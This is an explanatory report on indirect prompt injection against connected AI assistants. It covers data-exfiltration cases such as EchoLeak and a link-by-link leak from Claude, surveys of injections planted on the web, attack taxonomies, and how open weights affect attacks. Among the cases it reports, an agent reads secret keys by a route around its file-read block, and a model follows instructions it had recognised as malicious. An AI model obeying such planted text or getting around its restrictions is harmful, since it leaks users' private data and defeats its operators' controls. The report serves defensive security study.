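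A planted recommendation can be more persuasive than an advertisement because the agent can draw on the customer's personal information. In experiments by Wang and colleagues on sellers' product text, the seller knew nothing about the customer's circumstances. The injected text directed the agent to connect the product with whatever the customer needed, and the agent supplied the details from the customer's notes and history. With GPT-5 as the assistant, the share of simulated customers who chose the product rose by an average of 77 percentage points in one test environment, 47 in another and 34 in a third. Real customers may be harder to persuade than language models playing customers, but it is still troubling that the seller benefited from private information it never received.

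Once an agent has tools, injected text can alter its actions. Wen and colleagues distinguish between changing which tool the agent calls and changing the data it puts into a call. If the joinery's assistant sent an email nobody had requested, the injected text would have changed which tool it called. If an employee asked the assistant to send an invoice and it went out with the wrong bank account, the injected text would have changed only the data. I expect the wrong bank account would go unnoticed for longer, because the employee is expecting an invoice to go out.

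An agent may also find its own way around a restriction. In November 2025, the security company PromptArmor planted instructions in an online integration guide and had Google's coding tool Antigravity consult it. Antigravity's settings blocked its file-reading tools from opening a file of passwords and access keys. According to Willison, the model opened the file with a general command-line tool that the block did not cover, and sent the keys out through a browser.

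A model can identify an injected instruction as malicious and still follow it. This happened in six of the 5,200 summarising runs by Khodayari and colleagues.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can place an instruction in the untrusted content that makes the model send the private data to them. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, even if the model is easy to steer.

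The joinery's assistant has all three. The inbox provides two, because it contains both customers' bank details and emails from strangers. The third is the ability to send email. Removing that ability would not be enough, because the assistant can also open web pages. Opening a page sends its address to the server that hosts it. An address can contain almost any text, so an attacker who gets the assistant to request a page with a customer's details in the address can collect them from the server's records.

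Outgoing channels are easy to overlook. Three of the cases that Willison has collected used features that hardly look like ways to send data:

- In September 2025, Abi Raghuram showed that a PDF with invisible text could make an agent in the workplace app Notion put a client list into a web search.
- In January 2026, PromptArmor got around a list of approved destinations in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. The list included Anthropic's own servers, so the agent could upload a victim's files to an attacker's Anthropic account.
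- In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its own user without approval. Opening such a message could load an image from an outside server, and the request for the image could carry private data with it.

Willison considers the outgoing channel the easiest of the three to remove without making a system much less useful. The joinery would have to give up automatic replies to customers and unrestricted web browsing, but losing these would hurt it less than disconnecting the inbox.

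The trifecta is a test only for data theft, so a system that passes it can still be unsafe. For instance, an agent with permission to delete files could destroy them without sending data anywhere.

### Two leaks and their repairs

EchoLeak is the best-known case of the trifecta in a commercial product. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's email and documents. An attacker only had to send one email containing hidden instructions. Once Copilot retrieved the email, the instructions could make Copilot collect private data and send it out. The attack combined several bypasses, including one for a classifier that Microsoft used to detect injected instructions (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*).

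Earlier attacks of this type put the stolen data in a link's address and relied on the user to click the link, but EchoLeak required no click. Information Security Buzz calls it the first known attack of its kind on a major AI assistant.

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, according to Willison (2025). It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft repaired it on its own servers in May, so customers did not need to install anything. Dark Reading's *Researchers Detail Zero-Click Copilot Exploit 'EchoLeak'* (2025) confirms that Microsoft did so before Aim Security published its findings in June. The repair closed this route but left the underlying weakness in place.

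A case from July 2026 involved a more careful design. Anthropic had anticipated that an attacker might try to make Claude put private data into a web address, so Claude's page-fetching tool opened only addresses that the user had typed or a web search had returned. Ordinary program code, not the model, enforced this rule.

Ayush Paul found that the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. He built a site where each link stood for a letter, with text that persuaded Claude to spell out the user's details by following one link after another. The order of the visits revealed the user's name, home city and employer, even though no single address contained anything private. Claude had kept these details in its memory of earlier conversations. Anthropic closed the gap by preventing the tool from following links in the pages it fetches. It did not pay Paul a reward, saying its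 own staff had already identified the problem.

Both companies could repair the product for every customer at once. The joinery runs its own assistant, so it would have to learn of a similar flaw and fix it itself.

### What people have planted on the live web

These cases show what is possible, but not how much injected text an assistant is likely to encounter. The web study by Khodayari and colleagues gives the most detailed answer so far. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of published attacks. Two reviewers then sorted the matches by labelling near-identical passages as groups, opening representative pages in a browser and going through the remaining cases one at a time.

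The researchers confirmed 12,075 injections in Common Crawl, on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts (a host is roughly one website), or about one page in 124,000. They found another 3,312 through Censys and Shodan, two search engines that scan internet-connected servers directly. They searched those two services for the phrases themselves, so only the Common Crawl figures can indicate how common injections are.

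The table shows the apparent aims of all 15,387 injections. Some have more than one, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disrupt automated processing, mostly by causing nonsense output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop models from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose visitors that are AI agents | 3,096 | 245 |
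| Replace the model's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain private information | 13 | 10 |

Most of these injections look like part of a dispute between website owners and the companies that collect their pages. Website owners wrote about 81% of the injections in Common Crawl, while comments and other user posts accounted for less than 2%. Calling them all attackers would be misleading, even though their text meets the definition of prompt injection. Only 13 injections were attempts to get private information, and nine of those were only requests for the operator's instructions.

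Fifty-four wording templates account for 95% of the injections. One of them appears on 1,018 hosts, half of those in the study, which suggests that many operators copied it from a common source. About 87% of the injections were invisible to human visitors. Injections also tend to stay in place. Of the pages for which the researchers could find a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection at that time.

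A search for known phrases mainly finds crude attacks, so the true number is higher, and the attacks it misses may well be more dangerous. The archive also leaves out most pages behind a login, and it would not reveal a site that shows its instructions only to certain agents. Paul's site, for example, displayed the malicious text only when the visitor identified itself as Claude.

Google searched several editions of the same archive and found a similar mix of pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away, with a few unsophisticated attempts at theft. Detections in its malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the counts, so it is unclear how many pages that increase represents.

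Unit 42's detections look more hostile than those of Khodayari and colleagues. Unit 42 classed 14% as attempts to destroy data, whereas Khodayari and colleagues put only about 1% in the closest category, planted commands. Unit 42 used its company's monitoring of web traffic, which may be more likely to pick up malicious sites than a general archive. Neither sample shows what proportion of the pages the joinery's assistant opens will contain an injection.

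### Demonstrations and criminal attacks

EchoLeak, Paul's alphabet and the leaks from Notion, Salesforce and Claude Cowork were all demonstrations by researchers, who reported the flaws they found and usually extracted their own data. These demonstrations show that an attack can succeed against a particular product at a particular time, but not that anyone has used it against a real victim.

Evidence of criminal use has grown during 2026. The phishing emails Barracuda described came from a real campaign, but the company did not say how widespread it was. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler documented. One used fake software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the criminals first raised their sites' search rankings so that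 agents would be more likely to find them. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for this type of attack by August.

These reports show that criminals plant instructions, but contain much less evidence about whether the instructions work. Unit 42 found a fraudulent advertisement for "military glasses" whose page contained 24 separate attempts to get an automated ad reviewer to approve it. The page's author apparently did not know which attempts, if any, would succeed. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working against an ad reviewer in actual use.

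Most of the companies that publish these findings also sell protection against the attacks, so they have a reason to emphasise the threat. But successful attacks are harder to observe than planted text, because security companies can search the web for injected instructions but rarely see what someone else's assistant did after processing them. In the experiment by Lan and colleagues, the leak appeared in the network traffic and almost never in the answer. If the joinery kept no record of its assistant's outgoing requests, it could leak a customer's bank details and have no evidence of the leak to report.

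## How security surveys classify the attacks

If a stranger's email makes a firm's assistant leak a customer's bank details, the firm needs a name for the attack to look up how others prevent it, and security researchers have proposed many. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis compared 44 taxonomies, standards and sets of labels for prompt injection and jailbreaks, with 1,488 categories between them. Just over half of the categories, 779, concerned how an attacker constructs the injected text. The others concerned, for example, the attacker's goal or the route by which the text arrives. Much of the apparent disagreement between the schemes arises because they classify different features of an attack.

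### What the attacker controls and wants

The April 2026 survey by Chu describes an attacker by four properties:

- *Position.* An external attacker can only place content where the system may find it. A semi-trusted attacker has some legitimate access, as an ordinary user does. A supply-chain attacker can tamper with the models, tools or software that make up the system.
- *Knowledge.* A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs, a grey-box attacker knows the model's architecture but not its weights, and a white-box attacker knows everything.
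- *Goal.* The attacker may want private data (confidentiality), a change in what the system does (integrity) or a system that stops working (availability).
- *Persistence.* The attacker may act once or keep up a campaign over many sessions.

Chu also records which of seven layers of the system an attack exploits. The layers are the model, its planning, its memory, its tools, its messages to other agents, the outside components that the operator installs, and the logs and oversight that should make someone accountable. Indirect prompt injection belongs to the tool layer, because the injected text usually arrives in a tool's output. Another label records whether the harm occurs immediately, later in the same session, in a later session through memory, or at a time unrelated to sessions, as when a backdoor stays inactive until it is triggered. Chu made 144 such classifications of published papers,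 and 105 of them concern harm within a single session.

The layers are meant to show operators where to put their controls. Chu objects that lists organised by type of attack can put incidents that need different fixes under one label. An older OWASP list, for example, counted both of these incidents as insecure plugins: a tool server secretly copied outgoing emails to an outsider, and a file in a software project made GitHub Copilot run an attacker's commands. Checking components before installing them would help with the tool server, while the Copilot case calls for limits on what a tool's output can trigger. OWASP no longer has that category, but Chu found the same problem with the label "prompt injection".

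The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025). It sorts attacks by the attacker's objective and then by what the attacker must control. The objectives are the three that Chu lists, though NIST calls confidentiality "privacy", plus "misuse enablement", which means getting around the owner's restrictions on how a system is used. An attacker may control some of the training data, the queries to the model, the resources the model takes in while running, or the model's parameters. For indirect prompt injection, the attacker needs to control only a resource, such as an email.

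### How the attacker produces the text

Another way to classify attacks is by how much work and access they take. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, reviewed 78 papers that had appeared by October 2025, 37 of them about attacks. They divided the attacks into heuristic ones, which rely on a person's ideas about what will work, and optimised ones, in which a program searches for effective text.

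Heuristic methods were used in 23 papers. In 16 of these, a person wrote the text, in three another language model wrote it, and in four the attacker put the instruction into an unusual format that a filter might miss. The other 14 papers used optimisation. Six of them used gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would alter the model's output. Calculating gradients generally requires the model's weights. The other eight tried many variants and kept the ones that produced the best responses.

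The unusual formats fit awkwardly into this scheme because they describe how the text looks, not how the attacker produced it. A person or a program could write in any of them. Otherwise, the scheme helps estimate who could mount an attack. A rival joiner with a grudge could write a malicious email by hand but is unlikely to run a gradient search.

### What the text does to the model

PIAtlas, the classification that Damianakis and Psounis published in October 2026, covers only how attackers construct the injected text. They describe a model's handling of an instruction as six decisions, which they intend as a simplification of its behaviour, not an account of its architecture. Each decision depends on a different part of the text, which an attacker can change without changing the request, so PIAtlas has six classes, one for each decision.

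| Class | What the attacker changes |
| --- | --- |
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself, for instance its emphasis or its claimed priority over other instructions |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source, by imitating the format of trusted input |
| Obfuscation | The legibility, by keeping the meaning but using a form that filters are less likely to recognise |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply, through a claim about the writer or the real world |
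| Scenario framing | The situation, by giving the model a different role or an imaginary setting |
| Output coercion | The form of the answer, through constraints that make a refusal less likely |

One attack can belong to several classes. Damianakis and Psounis classify borderline cases by which part of the text the attack's words change. Claiming authority in ordinary prose is social engineering, while making the same claim with a fake system label is structural spoofing. They do not regard their six classes as final. None of the 1,488 older categories required a seventh, which is encouraging, but an unpublished method of attack would not appear in any of them.

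*AttackEval* (Wang, 2026) sorts attacks into ten categories in three groups. *Syntactic* attacks change the surface of the text. A direct override is an open instruction to disregard earlier ones, role impersonation gives the model an unrestricted persona, obfuscation disguises the wording, and instruction wrapping places the instruction inside structured data. *Contextual* attacks exploit the order in which text arrives. Context tampering adds a false statement that the original task is finished, and payload splitting spreads an instruction over several pieces. *Semantic or social* attacks use persuasion: emotional manipulation appeals to distress or urgency, reward framing uses flattery or promises, threat coercion uses warnings about the consequences of refusing, and narrative tampering presents the request as fiction or a hypothetical.

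The two schemes overlap a good deal, but Wang's groups are less consistent. Wang classifies an assigned persona as syntactic and a fictional setting as semantic, although attackers use both to get the model to respond as if its situation were different. PIAtlas puts both under scenario framing.

### The lists that practitioners use

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks risks by priority. The current edition, released in August (OWASP, 2026), puts prompt injection first, as every edition has since 2023. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the next two as sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which means a system has more power to act than it should. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the injection entry now also covers attacks that cross between media such as text and images, instructions that persist in memory,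 and the damage agents can do.

The ranking is based mostly on professional judgement. Cyber Security News reports that a practitioner vote counted for roughly 75% and incident data for 25%. The data covered 7,714 incidents, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that relatively few involved prompt injection. First place therefore doesn't mean that prompt injection has caused the most recorded harm. Prompt injection may still deserve first place, since a successful injection is easy to miss.

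MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. ATLAS divides prompt injection into the usual direct and indirect forms and a third, triggered form. MITRE D3FEND's *Indirect* mentions multimedia as well as text. MITRE D3FEND's *Triggered* describes injections that a user's action or another event sets off, often in an agent.

Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, argue that the injection is only the first step of a longer attack, whereas the work above all classifies the injection itself. They divide the attack into seven stages: initial access (getting in), privilege escalation (gaining more power), reconnaissance (looking around), persistence (staying in place), command and control (sending further orders), lateral movement (spreading to other systems) and action on the objective (doing the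 intended harm). A short attack can skip most of these stages.

### One email under every scheme

In the EchoLeak attack, a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out private data. How the attack is classified depends heavily on the scheme. Damianakis and Psounis classified the email themselves. The classifications in the other rows of the table come from applying each scheme's definitions to the published facts.

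| Scheme | How EchoLeak fits | What the label omits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chu | External, black-box, one-off attack on confidentiality, at the tool layer, with immediate effect | The wording of the email |
| NIST | Indirect prompt injection that uses control of a resource to compromise privacy | The wording, and how the data got out |
| Wang, Li and colleagues | Indirect black-box attack on confidentiality, probably with handwritten text | Why the wording worked |
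| PIAtlas | Instruction manipulation and social engineering | The email route and the theft of data |
| Wang, *AttackEval* | Closest to the semantic or social group, but no category fits well | The route and the theft |
| OWASP | Prompt injection that leads to sensitive information disclosure | The attacker's knowledge, and the wording |
| MITRE ATLAS | Indirect injection, and arguably triggered injection too | How the data got out, which needs an entry of its own |
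| Schneier and colleagues | Initial access by email, then action on the objective | The wording |

The PIAtlas entry explains how the email got past Microsoft's classifier. The email's writer addressed the instructions to the human recipient, presented them as routine steps and used compliance as a pretext for not mentioning the email. This explanation would help someone testing a better classifier, but not an engineer who had to close the route by which the data left, since PIAtlas deliberately ignores routes. Damianakis and Psounis classified thirteen real incidents and found that none needed more than three classes. They acknowledge that in many of these incidents the decisive trick was in the delivery, not the wording.

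The email fits two of MITRE's categories, indirect and triggered, because it did nothing until a user's question led Copilot to retrieve it. In Chu's time classes, an attack counts as crossing sessions only if it writes to the assistant's memory. An email that sits in the joinery's inbox for a month before a search finds it would therefore count as immediate, even though the firm had a month to delete it.

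The NIST and Chu labels are the more practical starting point for the joinery because they show who could write to the inbox and which tool layer needs attention. The firm can act on both without knowing how the next email will be worded.

### Shared distinctions and conflicting terms

Damianakis and Psounis found that the standards from NIST, MITRE and OWASP share little beyond the split between direct and indirect injection. That split suits connected assistants because it separates users who attack a system from outsiders who attack its users.

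The term "jailbreak" causes the most confusion. In an earlier edition, NIST treated jailbreaking as a kind of direct prompt injection, which Willison (2024) called a misclassification. The 2025 edition largely avoids the problem by putting both in a broader category, "direct prompting attack". *OWASP LLM01*, an entry that predates the current OWASP list, calls jailbreaking a form of prompt injection, and MITRE D3FEND's *Direct* counts the use of a model to generate harmful content as direct prompt injection. Under PIAtlas, jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap, but neither contains the other. Jailbreaking a model that has no operator's instructions is not prompt injection, because there are no such instructions to override. A figure for "prompt injection" can therefore include many attacks that don't involve connected data.

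The meaning of "supply chain" varies almost as much. Suppose a supplier's PDF contains hidden instructions and an employee saves it to the joinery's document store. Wang, Li and colleagues would call this supply-chain injection, a term they use for instructions planted in retrieval stores as well as in training data. NIST would call it indirect prompt injection, and Chu puts poisoned document stores in the memory layer.

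Even "semantic" has almost opposite meanings. In *AttackEval*, semantic attacks are fluent sentences meant to persuade, while Wang, Li and colleagues use the word for text produced by an automated search that has no evident meaning to a person.

Differences over "success" matter more, because they affect the numbers. Most studies count an attack as successful if the attacker's goal is reached. In *AttackEval*, Wang counts it as successful if the text gets past a filter to the model, whatever the model then does. With no filter, every attack has a success rate of 100% by definition. Wang's most striking figure, 97.6% for obfuscation combined with emotional manipulation, isn't a measurement at all. Wang calculated it from the separate rates of 76% and 44% with this formula:

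*P*(A and B combined) = *P*(A) + *P*(B) − *P*(A)*P*(B) + *ε*

Without the last term, the formula gives the chance that at least one of two independent attempts succeeds, which is about 86.6%. The remaining 11 percentage points come from *ε*, which Wang added on the assumption that the two methods reinforce each other. That assumption may well be true, but the experiment did not test it.

### What the public test sets contain

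With a shared set of classes, researchers can check which kinds of attack are being tested. Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets into a collection of 444,498 injected instructions and classified 8,663 templates from it. Of these, 4,663 came from thirteen benchmarks with prepared attacks. The other 4,000 were a random sample from LLMail-Inject, a contest in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adapt their attempts to its defences.

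Claude Opus 5.5 assigned the classes and quoted the words that justified each one. The first author also labelled 300 templates without seeing the model's answers, and the two sets of labels had an agreement score of 0.97 out of 1. One person's check cannot show whether other experts would apply the classes the same way.

| Class | Share of benchmark templates | Share of contest templates |
| --- | --- | --- |
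| Instruction manipulation | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | 8% | 12% |

The benchmark attacks are fairly simple, and 77% of them use only one or two classes. Benchmarks for agents are particularly narrow. AgentDojo covers four classes, including obfuscation, which appears in only three of its 36 templates. InjecAgent, another widely used benchmark, covers two. None of the four agent benchmarks that Damianakis and Psounis single out includes scenario framing. A low attack success rate on one of these four shows resistance to some kinds of injection but provides little evidence about the rest.

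They also conclude that attackers who can adapt favour the classes that benchmarks neglect. The table supports this for obfuscation and structural spoofing, but less clearly for social engineering. One benchmark, ASB, supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 prepared templates and contains no social engineering. Without ASB, the benchmark share of social engineering would rise from 29% to about 52%, not far below the contest's 67%. Obfuscation would rise only to about 9%, and structural spoofing would fall slightly, so ASB does not explain the gaps in those two classes.

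The contest figures count attempts, and only about 2% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and a similar contest achieved their goal. The contestants also had a reason to disguise their text because they faced filters, which an attacker would not face with an unfiltered assistant like the joinery's. Structural spoofing still deserves more attention than it gets in the official lists. It appears in three-quarters of the contest templates, but MITRE ATLAS has a category for it while NIST and OWASP do not.

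### From white-box attacks on models to black-box attacks on agents

Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that research has moved from white-box attacks on bare models towards black-box attacks on agents. They consider the newer attacks more practical, since an outsider can rarely inspect the model inside someone else's product. Of the 37 attack papers they survey, 28 cover black-box attacks and nine cover white-box attacks. Two of those nine concern poisoning training data, which an attacker cannot do by downloading finished weights.

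These totals cover the whole collection, so they cannot show a change over time. They also depend on which papers were selected. Wang, Li and colleagues excluded work on jailbreaks, where gradient methods have been prominent, and one of their two search phrases was "LLM agent attacks". The trend is still believable, because few agents existed to attack when this research began. It shows what researchers choose to study, and criminals may prefer different attacks.

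If most published attacks work without the weights, keeping the weights secret does not stop them. Switching to a closed model would protect the joinery from the stranger's email only if that model happened to be better at resisting it. In preliminary experiments by Damianakis and Psounis, a language model repeatedly refined AgentDojo's attacks against two closed models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and the open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B, and eventually succeeded on a high share of the tasks. Because the procedure worked on closed models, it cannot depend on published weights, although it did have the advantage of knowing the user's task.

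NIST warns that attackers can develop text on an open-weight model, where they have white-box access, and then use it against a closed, black-box system. One paper that Wang, Li and colleagues classify as a black-box method relied on the internal activity of a substitute model, so the two kinds of access are less distinct than the counts suggest.

The usual scale of attacker knowledge also doesn't fit the joinery's situation well. Chu's grey-box attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. A stranger who found out which model the joinery uses could download the exact weights, but would still have to guess the firm's instructions, its tools and what else was in the inbox.

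## What published weights change for attackers and defenders

A stranger who learns which open-weight model the joinery uses can download the same weights and study them. Zingg and colleagues conclude that openness probably raises the success rate of attacks or reduces the resources they require. The claim that published weights make the joinery's assistant easier to hijack depends on five others: the attacker can rehearse in private, the model's internal computations help the attacker search for effective text, an attack found this way works elsewhere, nobody can recall or reliably repair a released model, and the download comes without the provider's filters. Some of these are much better supported than others, and several matter mainly for misuse.

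### Removing refusals is a different attack

Much of the evidence about the dangers of open weights concerns fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. It is a cheap way to remove a model's refusals. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten examples and less than $0.20 were enough to undo a model's safety training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) states that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

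Anyone who does this changes only their own copy, which does not help a stranger get bank details out of the joinery's.

Published weights affect prompt injection in one indirect way, because attackers can use a language model to write the injected text. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *SecPO* that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refuse to help with this, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still help. They want developers of the strongest models to withhold such help from attackers, so that defenders have the better tools. Published weights make that harder, since a user can train the refusals away. This drawback of openness affects everyone who runs a connected assistant, so the joinery would face the same attackers if it switched to a closed model.

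### Rehearsing in private

An attack on a real assistant gives the attacker little feedback. If the stranger's email produces no reply, the model may have ignored the instruction, or no employee may have asked a question that would retrieve the email yet. With a copy of the model, the stranger can build an imitation of the joinery's assistant and see the result of every attempt. Casper and colleagues point out that the provider of a closed model can check who its customers are and watch for misuse, but nobody can centrally monitor an open-weight model.

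Repeated attempts do work. Chen and colleagues retrained the open-weight Qwen 3.6 27B to resist injection and then attacked it up to 800 times per task. Successful attacks took 227 attempts on average. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for direct injection. The strongest defences that relied on the model's own judgement held for 247 to 277 rounds and then failed almost completely. Someone at a firm of fifteen would probably notice two hundred strange emails, but an attacker who has the model's weights can make those attempts unseen on their own computer.

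Attackers can also practise on closed models, since anyone can buy access to one and connect it to an invented inbox. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who rents a commercial model to write the injections and learns only whether each one succeeds. This attacker has no weights and does not know the user's request or which defence is in place. PIGuard, a filter built to detect injections, had blocked every attack from a fixed list on an agent running the closed GPT-4o mini. Against the adaptive attacker, the attack success rate rose to 28%. Chen and colleagues estimate that this kind of search costs less than $200 for a full test of 80 tasks, with up to 800 attempts at each.

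Published weights therefore give the attacker secrecy more than a new ability. How much the secrecy helps depends on whether providers notice people practising injections on their services, which is hard to judge from outside. Whether attackers practise on published weights or on a provider's service, they still have to guess the context of the real attack. Chen and colleagues gave their attacker the user's request and the surrounding data, but acknowledge that a real attacker may not have them.

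### What internal access adds

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a level of access between black-box and white-box, in which the attacker sees the model's output and the probability the model assigned to each possible token. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can see these probabilities and the model's internal computations.

An attacker with the weights can use the model's probabilities to measure how close a failed attempt came to working, and its gradients to guide the search for better text. The output alone often shows only that the attempt failed.

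White-box attacks, which use access to a model's internals, have worked against serious defences. In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) attacked StruQ and SecAlign, two methods that train a model to ignore instructions in its data, and succeeded up to 70% of the time. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) also treats white-box attacks as the harder test, although its own defence reportedly worked against attacks both with and without internal access.

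The best evidence against a large white-box advantage comes from Nasr and colleagues, who had every reason to use the strongest method available. They attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and injection, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and achieved rates above 90% against most of them. Yet they call gradient attacks "still unreliable" and generally recommend methods that work directly on the text. Because text consists of separate tokens and a small change in wording can have a large, unpredictable effect, gradients often fail to show which changes will help. One well-known gradient method evaluates the model about 256,000 times to optimise just twenty tokens. Human attackers did better, succeeding in every scenario of a contest with more than 500 participants.

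Chen and colleagues add that gradient methods tend to produce unreadable text, which a filter can catch by measuring how improbable the text is, but the joinery's assistant has no such filter. Their other results are more persuasive evidence that attackers can succeed without the weights. They attacked a Qwen model trained with Meta-SecAlign, a successor to SecAlign, using three methods that needed no internal access, and each succeeded at least 90% of the time on a test of simple instructions. The tests differ too much to compare these rates with the 70% that Pandya and colleagues reached.

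Access to a model's weights helps attackers, but it is currently seldom decisive. It could matter more as models become harder to hijack with handwritten prompts, because attackers will then have more to gain from using gradients to guide their search.

### Whether the attack works elsewhere

An attack found on a private copy is useful only if it also works on the target. If the joinery runs the same weights, the remaining obstacle is that the context may differ. A real attacker plants one text without knowing what the employee will ask, so Ma and colleagues score each injection across several user requests.

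The joinery's weights may also be slightly different. Users often compress a model by storing each weight less precisely, so that it fits on a cheaper machine. When Chen and colleagues compressed the original Qwen 3.6 27B to eight bits per weight, the success rate of a fixed set of attacks fell from 27% to 11%. The drop shows how sensitive an attack can be to small changes in the model, but compression is not a defence, because the attacker can compress a copy too.

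Attacks can also transfer to different models. Zingg and colleagues cite white-box attacks that worked on other models, some of them unrelated, and infer that publishing one model's weights may make all models less safe. NIST's warning about attacks developed on open-weight models and used on closed ones depends on such transfer. Bengio and colleagues add that these weaknesses are harder to find on the closed model because its provider monitors use. Keeping a fine-tuned version private may not help much. According to *One Leak Away* (2025), access to a pretrained model increases the risk of jailbreaks in the versions that others fine-tune from it. Jailbreak results show that attacks can transfer, but they are a poor guide to how often a prompt injection in an email would.

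If injected text did transfer easily, the joinery would gain less by switching to a closed model.

### No recall and no certain repair

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than three million downloads a month, which the company cannot recall. A hosting site can delete a model, which stops many casual users, but Bengio and colleagues note that anyone who has kept a copy can still use and share it.

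Published models are also hard to repair. Most patches for ordinary software change a few lines of code, and app stores and automatic updaters deliver them. Zingg and colleagues argue that language models have no equivalent. Fine-tuning a model to remove a weakness is unreliable and sometimes only hides the weakness better, so the developer can be certain it is gone only by retraining from scratch, which is very expensive. Even then, the owner of an offline copy may never hear about the new version, or may have altered the old one so much that the update no longer works with it.

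Published weights cannot be recalled, which is decisive for misuse because old copies remain as dangerous as ever. A firm's exposure to prompt injection depends on the version it runs, so a vulnerable copy on someone else's computer does no harm to a firm that has already replaced its own.

Developers of closed models cannot patch this weakness in the ordinary sense either. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google made Gemini 2.5 more resistant by fine-tuning it on attacks, and how it planned to keep improving the training for later models. Chen and colleagues applied the same kind of remedy to an open-weight model, Qwen 3.6 27B. With a prepared set of attacks, retraining took seven hours on eight data-centre processors. The attack success rate in simulated office tasks, at up to 800 attempts each, fell from 81% to 9%. Zingg and colleagues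 ask for certainty, but that is too high a standard here. A partial repair of this size is well worth having, provided the firm does not treat it as complete.

Updates are harder to deliver for open-weight models than for closed ones, and this is probably the most serious disadvantage of open weights for a small firm. A closed provider can update every customer at once, as Microsoft did after EchoLeak, while a firm of fifteen people running an open-weight model may have nobody whose job is to find, test and install a better version.

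### Filters that do not come with the download

Closed providers often surround their models with filters and monitors, which don't come with downloaded weights. These safeguards can make a large difference. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, nothing leaked through a filter on the model's output in 15,000 attacks, while every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. Those attackers were users trying to make the model disclose something. Filtering would be harder for the joinery, because its assistant sometimes has good reason to send a customer's details to that customer.

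Casper and colleagues stress that anyone running an open-weight model can easily switch off such filters, which is a serious problem when that person wants to misuse the model. But the joinery has no reason to switch off its own filter, and the stranger has no access to it. Since a filter is separate from the weights, the joinery can add one to any model it downloads.

An organization that runs an open-weight model has to know that it needs a filter, choose one and keep it up to date. If it picks a filter that anyone can download, an attacker can test attacks on both the filter and the model. Zingg and colleagues found some evidence that access to a model's guardrails makes attacks more successful. Secrecy gives a provider's filter an advantage, but EchoLeak still got past Microsoft's.

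### Whether fine-tuning weakens resistance

A joinery might fine-tune its model on ten years of price quotations so that the assistant writes in the firm's style. This could weaken the developer's training against prompt injection, even though nothing in the quotations teaches the model to obey strangers, because every new example rewards the model for doing what the text asks.

In *CyberLLMInstruct*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) fine-tuned seven open-weight models on 54,928 cybersecurity questions and answers, and all seven became less secure against every type of attack tested. Llama 3.1 8B's score for resisting prompt injection fell from 0.95 to 0.15, where higher is safer. But the training data deliberately included malware, phishing and other malicious material, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen if a firm fine-tuned a model on price quotations for staircases.

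*Accidental Vulnerability* (2025) examines training on more ordinary specialist data. Data on some subjects, such as law and cybersecurity, made models more vulnerable, and the choice of data mattered more than the method of attack. The models kept their general abilities, so a firm that checked only whether the assistant still worked well would not notice the added vulnerability. *Objective Matters* (2026) compares training methods and finds that some reduce safety more than others. One method included examples in which the user openly asks for bad behaviour. It improved the model's skills about as much as standard fine-tuning but left it considerably less vulnerable, possibly because the model did not learn to answer every prompt.

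These two studies measured resistance to harmful requests from users. None of the three studies tested indirect injection on a model trained on harmless data, so the risk to the joinery is plausible but unmeasured.

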